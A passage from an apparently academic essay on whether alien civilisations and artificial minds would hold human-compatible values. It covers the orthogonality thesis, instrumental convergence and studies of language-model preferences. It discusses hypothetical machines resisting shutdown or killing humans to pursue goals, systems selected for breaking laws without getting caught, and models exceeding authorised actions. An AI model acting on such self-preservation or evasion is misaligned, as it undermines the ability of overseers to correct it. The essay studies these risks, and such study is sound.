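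The game doesn't rule out parricide. Suppose a father is old and ill, and the chance that he and his son will share another meal is 0.1. That is below 0.5, so the son does better by taking the food now, and their dealings with each other don't protect the father. Other people might protect him, because anyone who expects to grow old has a reason to support a rule against killing the old. In a species whose adults all died before their young grew up, nobody would have that reason.

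Living together probably pushes intelligent species towards some of the same rules. A technological species with no idea of a broken promise would be surprising. The pressure is much weaker on rules about who may eat whom, or about what a father owes his children.

### Room for the rite

Suppose one of the people who coded the 60 societies visits the mantids with the coders' list of examples. "Helping family members" covers the father who feeds his young. "Adopting local conventions" and joining in group events cover everyone at the ceremony. Withstanding pain counts as bravery, and one of the human examples that Curry and colleagues give is the Maasai warrior ideal, which includes an "ascetic commitment to self-sacrifice" in battle. The coder would record the mantids as approving of family, group and courage, and in her table they would look like any other society.

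Once the chemists invent the paste, the entry for family no longer applies, but the other two still do. A mantid who values the rite for its own sake can therefore accept all seven rules.

Reciprocity can support the rite even though nobody can repay a dead male, because his neighbours can repay his children. If they feed the young of males who gave themselves and turn away the young of males who ran, a father who cares about his children has a reason to stay even when his body adds nothing to their diet. The neighbours feed the orphans because others will shun them if they don't. Groups can use this kind of pressure to maintain almost any custom, useful or not. Smith and Kurzban claim that people have starved because they would not kill cows they held sacred.

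The pressure does have limits. If mantids killed all their best hunters every spring, the village would go hungry and other villages would replace it. A milder consideration is that the rite deprives a male's friends of the catch he might have shared with them for another forty years. Once the young no longer need the meal, mantids who cared only about their own food supply would gradually have less reason to keep the custom, and those who still keep it think something else matters more.

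### When the weaker side can't retaliate

The hunters cooperate because each of them can hurt the other by refusing to share. Suppose mantids with far better weapons land near a human town and start to trade. The mantids get 3 from each honest exchange and 5 if they take what they want. The humans can't fight back, hide their goods or move away, so the mantids can take everything again the next day, and their payoff stays at 5 instead of falling to 1.

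The mantids then expect 3/(1 − d) from trading and 5/(1 − d) from taking. Taking is better whatever d is, even if they are almost certain to keep meeting the same humans.

The humans needn't be as strong as the mantids to change this. Suppose that after a theft they can hold the mantids' payoff down to w a day, by burning crops or hiding tools. Trading is now at least as good for the mantids when

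d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − w).

When w is 1, d has to be at least 0.5, as it did for the hunters. When w is 2, d has to be at least 0.67, and when w is 3, trading can't last unless another exchange is certain. The humans have to be able to make theft less rewarding than honest trade. If they can only reduce the mantids' gain from 5 to 4, the mantids will keep stealing.

All of this could be true even if the mantids are honest with one another. The economist Robin Hanson, who also replied to Brin, observes that academics can be polite to their equals while writing unfair reviews of rivals who can't retaliate. He thinks human violence has declined partly because people have learned to pick fewer pointless fights, but that people have also become quicker to exploit those who can't fight back. He concludes that aliens who treat their equals well may still treat humans badly.

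The evidence from human societies points the same way. Under the property rule, coders counted not stealing "from your group at least". Alfano and colleagues found reports that Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and that on the island of Wogeo, near New Guinea, young men's relatives laughed when the men stole vegetables from another village. Replying to their critics, Curry and colleagues say their theory predicts that people will regard harm as morally neutral in some conflicts between groups, when neither side can gain from cooperating.

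Even inside the group, the rules may depend on people's ability to hurt one another. In another comment on that paper, the economist Herbert Gintis argues that weapons made early human societies more equal. Once anyone could kill the strongest man in his sleep, leaders had to persuade people instead of bullying them. If he is right, human fairness comes partly from people being about equally dangerous to one another. That balance would not exist between humans and visitors able to travel between stars.

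### Would advanced aliens be kind anyway?

In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) expect any aliens we meet to be much more powerful than we are, since humans have had radio for only about a century and most other civilisations would be older. The outcome of contact would therefore depend largely on what the aliens wanted. They call a civilisation selfish if it values only its own members' interests, and universalist if it gives the things it values equal weight wherever they occur. A civilisation that is selfish in this sense could still be fair and generous to its own members.

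They give several reasons to hope for cooperation. Refusing to cooperate is risky, so aggressive civilisations may tend to destroy themselves before they get far. Those that grow too fast may also exhaust their resources and collapse. Any that last long enough to meet us would then have learned restraint, and they might have no need of Earth.

This would explain why long-lived aliens are careful with their own planets, but it doesn't show that they would care about ours. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people can protect an ecosystem purely for their own benefit, and that a civilisation that expanded as fast as it safely could might still destroy humanity.

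The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that advanced aliens would be as civilised as many people hope. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) suggests that natural selection may act between species from different planets, and may favour those that hide or attack. Even a peaceful species might destroy a neighbour that kept sending out radio signals, for fear of what the signals would attract. This could happen even if the two species agreed about honesty, courage and the love of children.

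But Kent also sees a reason for restraint, since an attacker reveals its position and somebody stronger may be watching. In the traders' case, this would lower w, because the mantids would have to fear a punishment that the humans couldn't inflict. Kent offers all this as speculation, and it is unclear whether the fear would make the mantids trade honestly or kill any witnesses.

A more hopeful possibility is that evolved minds apply their values more widely than the pressures that produced them require. A mantid who has learned to hate cheating may refuse to cheat even those who can't retaliate. Something similar may have happened among humans. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that those with more trade and money gave more prominence to trust and to universalist moral values. He has tentative evidence that trade was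 partly responsible. People who regularly deal with strangers may come to think they owe honesty to everyone, including strangers who have nothing to trade.

It is hard to know how far such a value would extend. Merchants in the same port could be honest with foreign customers and also trade slaves. Barkow thinks some intelligent species might not extend their values to outsiders at all. If their ancestors had competed for a very long time with another intelligent species, they could be "obligate xenophobes", loyal to one another and convinced that peace with aliens was madness.

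Universalist values would protect humans more than loyalty to one's own kind would, but they wouldn't make humans safe. Baum and colleagues include universalists among the aliens who might harm us on purpose, for example to put our resources to better use. Visitors who wanted there to be as much life as possible, and who could rebuild Earth to support ten times as much, might give human lives the same weight as their own and still decide to rebuild.

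Baum and colleagues point out that an alien civilisation could be as divided as humanity, so the visitors may not all agree. If enough mantids refused to deal with anyone who robbed the humans, a thief would lose her trading partners at home, and w might fall back to 1 even though the humans were no stronger.

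## Can human-compatible values be assumed in advanced artificial minds?

Aliens would have evolved and would probably have had to get along with one another, but artificial minds need not have done either. Some people hope that a machine much cleverer than any human would also be wiser and kinder, so that nobody would have to work out how to make it safe. The machine's values wouldn't have to match human values, as long as humans could live well while it acted on its own.

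### Almost any goal with any intelligence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the best-known reason not to assume that advanced artificial minds will have human-compatible values. Its *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, as some mantids pursue the rite. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other.

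Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use this skill to pursue any goal. A chess program that looks ahead for winning moves could look ahead just as well for losing ones if someone reversed its scoring. Bostrom imagines an extremely intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

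Bostrom argues that high intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He thinks this could hold even if beliefs about what is good can motivate action by themselves, which Hume denied. A very intelligent machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand might want to count strongly enough to outweigh its moral beliefs, or it might never form such beliefs. It might also be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. So even if every fully rational agent would share some value, a machine could be dangerously good at planning without being fully rational.

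The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely or which people will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one about likelihood, which may lead them to exaggerate the danger. The criticism is fair, because the claim that a superintelligent machine would *probably* have terrible goals needs further evidence about how engineers make such machines and how well they can check the results. But the modest claim is enough to show that intelligence by itself doesn't guarantee good values.

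Bostrom does expect advanced minds to converge on some of the means to their goals. An agent is usually more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it continues to exist, has plenty of resources and keeps the same goal. A machine that counts sand and one that runs hospitals would both seek electricity. This could bring the machines into conflict with each other, or with humans who need the same power station.

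### What an optimist has to assume

To expect human-compatible values from intelligence alone, an optimist needs four claims to be true:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would find them.
3. Finding them would move it to act on them, even against its other goals.
4. Acting on them would leave humans alive and able to live well.

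The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the first three together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks covers all four with three premises because he combines the existence of moral truths and their discovery by reason into one. Separating them helps because a realist may think there is a truth about the mantids' rite that the mantids will never discover.

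Someone who finds each of the four claims plausible may still have less reason for optimism than she thinks. If, to use an invented figure, she is 80% confident of each claim given that the ones before it are true, her confidence in all four should be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The other 59% isn't the chance of disaster, because a machine could have good values for some other reason, such as careful training.

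If there are no moral truths, the machine has none to discover, and its values will depend on how people made it and what happened to it afterwards. This needn't be bad for humans, since an engineer who accepts error theory can still want to build a kind machine and may succeed. A Humean constructivist would say that the machine has reason to do whatever follows from its own values, so the sand-counting machine has reason to count sand.

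Even if there are moral truths, the machine may reflect on morality and still get it wrong, as some realists think the mantids do. It might do even worse than the mantids, because it may be good at planning but lack whatever ability moral knowledge requires. If it learned its morality from people, it could also have learned their mistakes.

It is less clear whether a machine that found the moral truths would act on them. Häggström imagines a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering, and answer, "Yes, but so what". *Motivational internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is moved, at least somewhat, to do it. If this view were correct and one of those standards were the true morality, the machine apparently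 couldn't dismiss the conclusion so easily.

Internalism is not enough to justify optimism, however, because a machine could be moved by its moral judgments but moved much more by something else. It might be slightly reluctant to kill humans and want very strongly to win at Go. Hendrycks points out that people's selfish motives often outweigh their moral ones, and the same could be true of machines.

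An internalist can also say that if a machine isn't motivated to act, it hasn't made a sincere moral judgment. It may predict perfectly which acts humans call wrong, as one of Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters could learn to do, without judging anything to be wrong. This reply protects internalism from the counterexample, but the machine is just as dangerous. The optimist must also show that any sufficiently intelligent mind must make sincere moral judgments, which internalism doesn't imply.

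### Would the true morality spare humans?

Even a machine that finds the moral truth and acts on it might not be safe. A utilitarian machine might replace humans with beings that are easier to make happy. Hendrycks argues that other familiar moral theories don't guarantee a good result either. A Kantian machine would refuse to lie to or kill humans, but it might do little to help them live well in a world designed by and for machines.

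The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose the principles of their society as if they didn't know what place they would have in it. If machines did this and allowed for the possibility of being human, humans might do very well. But Hendrycks observes that people who try Rawls's exercise rarely imagine that they might be cows, and machines could leave out humans just as easily.

Häggström discusses a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about what would follow if pleasure were the only good. A machine would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

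The worst case for humans is a machine that discovers the true morality and acts on it when that morality doesn't favour them. They are safer if the machine doesn't discover it or isn't motivated by it. Häggström notes that people could then give the machine whatever values they liked, though they would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) proposes eight moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports them and that his confidence ratings are subjective. He has high confidence in "recurprocity", the principle that a machine would treat humans well because it hopes that its own, more powerful successor will treat it well. But a successor wouldn't automatically copy this behaviour,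 just as people's kindness to ants wouldn't give aliens a reason to be kind to people.

Van Belle's list isn't altogether reassuring even if one accepts it. He has equally high confidence that a superintelligence would put its own needs before those of humans, and only low confidence that beings become more moral as they become more conscious. Nobody has observed such a mind, so even his "high" ratings rest on argument rather than measurement.

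### Could a machine think better of its goal?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument that AI is dangerous uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine would presumably need *general* intelligence, the ability to do whatever human minds can do, but better, to escape human control. But the claim that any goal can go with any intelligence is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a goal already set.

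General intelligence includes being able to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a child may let the child win, or leave the game because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who warn about such machines suppose that the program could think, "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't seem to expect it to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought but not the second, since a machine that can work out that it needs power to win should also be able to ask whether winning matters.

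Häggström replies that the machine could certainly ask whether another goal is better than its present one, but it would have to use its present goal as the standard for answering. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers devoting itself to ecosystems instead. If it predicts that it will make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will judge switching to be much worse.

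A paperclip maximizer would change its goal in special circumstances. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures it, threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the captive agrees to care about ecosystems. The captive agrees because doing so results in the most paperclips.

Häggström also points out that an intelligent mind should be good at rejecting falsehoods. It can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese without believing it. If "better" means only "better for winning at Go", then it is also false that keeping promises is better than breaking them when this makes no difference to the game. The machine would reject that claim because it is intelligent.

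As Häggström admits, this reply is partly circular. It assumes that a superintelligent mind can have a stable final goal, which his opponents dispute. If there are moral truths that any such mind would find and obey, "better" could mean morally better, and the paperclip machine would give up its goal.

Müller and Cannon's appeal to human experience is stronger, since people do reconsider their aims. But people usually have many aims, some vague and some in conflict. Someone who gives up a career to look after a sick parent is weighing the career against other things they value. Häggström suspects that this flexibility is partly confusion about what we want. A machine with similarly vague and conflicting values might change its mind as people do, and his paperclip machine would be a poor model of it.

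The outcome would still depend on the values the machine started with. The mantids have reconsidered the rite and kept it, although only because the case stipulates this. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with suggesting that a reflective machine's goals might settle at one of several resting points. Different starting goals wouldn't all lead to a single true morality, but a designer couldn't choose just any goal either. The designer would have to start the machine close enough to a resting point acceptable to humans. This view seems at least as plausible as either extreme, and it implies that reflection could move a machine away from human-compatible values as well as towards them.

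### A cow that wants you to eat it

Artificial minds could be much stranger than mantids, which agree with humans about so much because they too have children and neighbours. Bostrom observes that an intelligent alien would have evolved, so it wouldn't be very surprising if it cared about food, injury and its young. If its species were social, it might also resent cheats and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind needn't care about any of these things for their own sake.

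Dearnaley, who writes about how to give AI systems the right goals, makes a similar distinction in *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*. Evolved agents look after themselves and their relatives because their ancestors left more descendants by doing so, while constructed agents can have any goals their makers manage to give them. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he gives the example of the talking cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which wants people to eat it. He thinks such an animal would never evolve, though someone could build one.

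The male mantid also wants to be eaten, but his ancestors could have left more offspring by dying this way. The cow lets another species eat it and has no extra calves as a result. Natural selection couldn't favour that, so Dearnaley's point still holds.

Dearnaley is encouraged that engineers could build a machine that cares about human welfare and looks after itself only in order to help. He accepts the orthogonality thesis but compares a badly designed machine to an aeroplane that flies halfway to its destination and then dives into a city. People could build one, but they wouldn't do so on purpose. The comparison is a little too comforting, since aircraft makers learned much of what they know from crashes. Dearnaley expects that getting the goals right will take a lot of work and perhaps some luck.

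Hendrycks doubts that artificial minds will escape selection, because companies will keep and copy the systems that serve them best. Suppose one system is instructed never to break the law, and another is instructed not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal, so it may spread. Selection could therefore favour selfishness in machines even if nobody wanted it.

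Regulators and customers could push the other way by punishing companies whose systems break the law. But competition between companies differs from the pressure that shaped social animals. A system could succeed in the market without raising young, and if it became powerful enough, it wouldn't need human goodwill either. It would then have no more reason to be fair to outsiders who can't retaliate than mantids with far better weapons would.

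### Why agreement with humans is weak evidence

Today's language models seem much less alien than a sand-counter. A model asked whether cruelty is wrong will almost certainly say yes. This can look like the convergence optimists hope for, in which a new kind of mind thinks about morality and reaches the same conclusions as humans.

When a language model appears to share human values, inheritance from people is the more likely explanation. Developers first train the model to predict huge quantities of mostly human-written text, then to give answers that people approve of. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley describes a model after the first stage as a simulator of human writers. It can produce characters who fear death, although the model itself did not evolve that fear. He notes that each character seems to want to survive, while the model shows no such drive.

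Suppose a model would call cruelty wrong with 99% probability if it had discovered a moral truth, and with the same probability if it had merely learned how people talk. Its answer then gives us no reason to favour either explanation. Agreement among many models doesn't settle the matter either, because their answers aren't independent. Comparisons of human societies face the same difficulty, known as Galton's problem, since societies may share a custom through borrowing or common ancestry. The problem is worse for models because they learned from overlapping collections of text by one species.

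We would learn more from a mind trained without human moral opinions, for example one that learned mathematics and physics and dealt only with other artificial agents. If it came to care about those who could do nothing for it, without being rewarded for it, that would be some evidence that different minds converge on similar values.

Kindness learned from human writing would make a machine as safe as kindness it discovered for itself. But human writing also contains a great deal of cruelty and scheming, and a model could learn to talk about kindness without being disposed to act kindly in situations its training didn't cover. Bostrom warns that even a digital copy of a human brain, which would inherit human values much more directly, might lose the original's values while engineers copied or improved it.

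### What language models choose

Researchers have tried to measure what language models value by giving them choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes by answering "A" or "B", and presented each pair in both orders.

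They then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would predict the choices. Each outcome x gets an average score μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the average scores are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

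The scores predicted the choices better in larger models. Larger models also rarely had circular preferences, in which they preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

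Some of the values were alarming. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and calculated the exchange rates the choices implied. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued roughly ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. However, larger models tended to be more averse to gaining power by force.

More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from much of the same data. They didn't test this by training models on separate data, but it fits the other results better than the idea that more capable minds approach the moral truth. GPT-4o's odd valuation of American lives, for example, seems more likely to have come from its training than from moral insight.

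The forced-choice method makes a model express a preference whether or not it has one. Presenting the options in both orders and combining the answers helps, but a model that always answered "A" would then look indifferent between all the outcomes. *Incoherent Values?*, a 2026 study, tested models by varying the statements they had to evaluate and checking whether their preferences moved consistently in one direction. To give an invented example, a model that dislikes a mild injury should dislike a serious one more. The study found models substantially less coherent than earlier work had suggested and recommended some scepticism about "emergent values".

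Even a coherent set of preferences might have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the choice experiment with religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted scores predicted about 94% of the choices not used to fit them, so the earlier finding of coherence held up on this measure. Each ranking belongs to a single model, so this figure measures consistency within each model, not agreement between models.

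Next, the models wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. The researchers told each model in the prompt that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of pieces without knowing what the sponsor had promised. For comparison, the researchers also varied other parts of the prompt.

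| Prompt for the first piece | Prompt for the second piece | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea for special effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The models could evidently do better work, since urging them to make an effort improved it, but the prospect of an outcome they had "preferred" didn't improve it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices aren't evidence that its preferences motivate it in other situations.

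That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment covers only one kind of influence. A conscientious translator might do equally good work whichever charity her client supported, and her values would show in other decisions. Zhou and Ackerman mention research by Slama and colleagues (2026), which found that models' preferences did match their advice about donations and the requests they refused. The models' worse work for harmful causes also suggests that something like a value can affect what they produce, though a habit of avoiding such subjects, learned in training, may explain it instead.

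The evidence shows that language models' answers to moral choices often follow a pattern, that developers didn't intend all of it, and that it doesn't reliably predict the models' behaviour. This supports neither the optimistic view that models will have human-compatible values nor the view that they secretly want to rule the world.

Bad behaviour wouldn't establish what a system values either. If a highly capable model repeatedly went beyond what its developers had authorised in tests, its ability would not have made it obedient, but it might have misunderstood its instructions. A system with dreadful values, meanwhile, may follow instructions for as long as that suits it.

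### Putting the values in on purpose

Developers can try to give a machine human-compatible values even if nobody can assume it will have them. In an early attempt, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its preferences matched those of a citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations the retraining hadn't covered.

Another approach is to have the machine work out what people want and serve that. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested a small part of this. Software can use a language model to estimate how much a particular person would pay for something, then choose on that person's behalf. If the model estimates that someone would pay £30 for one lamp and £20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay £10 to swap the cheaper lamp for the dearer one. Ford and colleagues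 found that no single set of utilities could faithfully summarise the models' answers. This doesn't show what the models themselves value, but a machine designed to serve people could still serve them badly if it misjudges their preferences.

A machine could also understand its instructions perfectly and still have options that its makers never imagined. Conitzer reverses the roles in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, supposing that ants had made humans serve them. In one version, the ants have made humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony. The humans respond by building anteater farms. They release the animals beside the ants' nests and quickly spear them, but the anteaters sometimes eat many ants first.

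In another version, humans may do anything to protect ants except alter an anthill, which is sacred. They fill the galaxy with laboratories for the ants' defence. The ants stay on Earth because moving them would alter the anthills, and nobody can ask them whether they would have liked to go.

Conitzer assumes throughout that the humans really want what the ants have made them want, and he still finds no version completely satisfactory. With the anteater farms, the ants would be better off without any help, but they couldn't have forbidden the farms in advance because they have no idea what a farm is.
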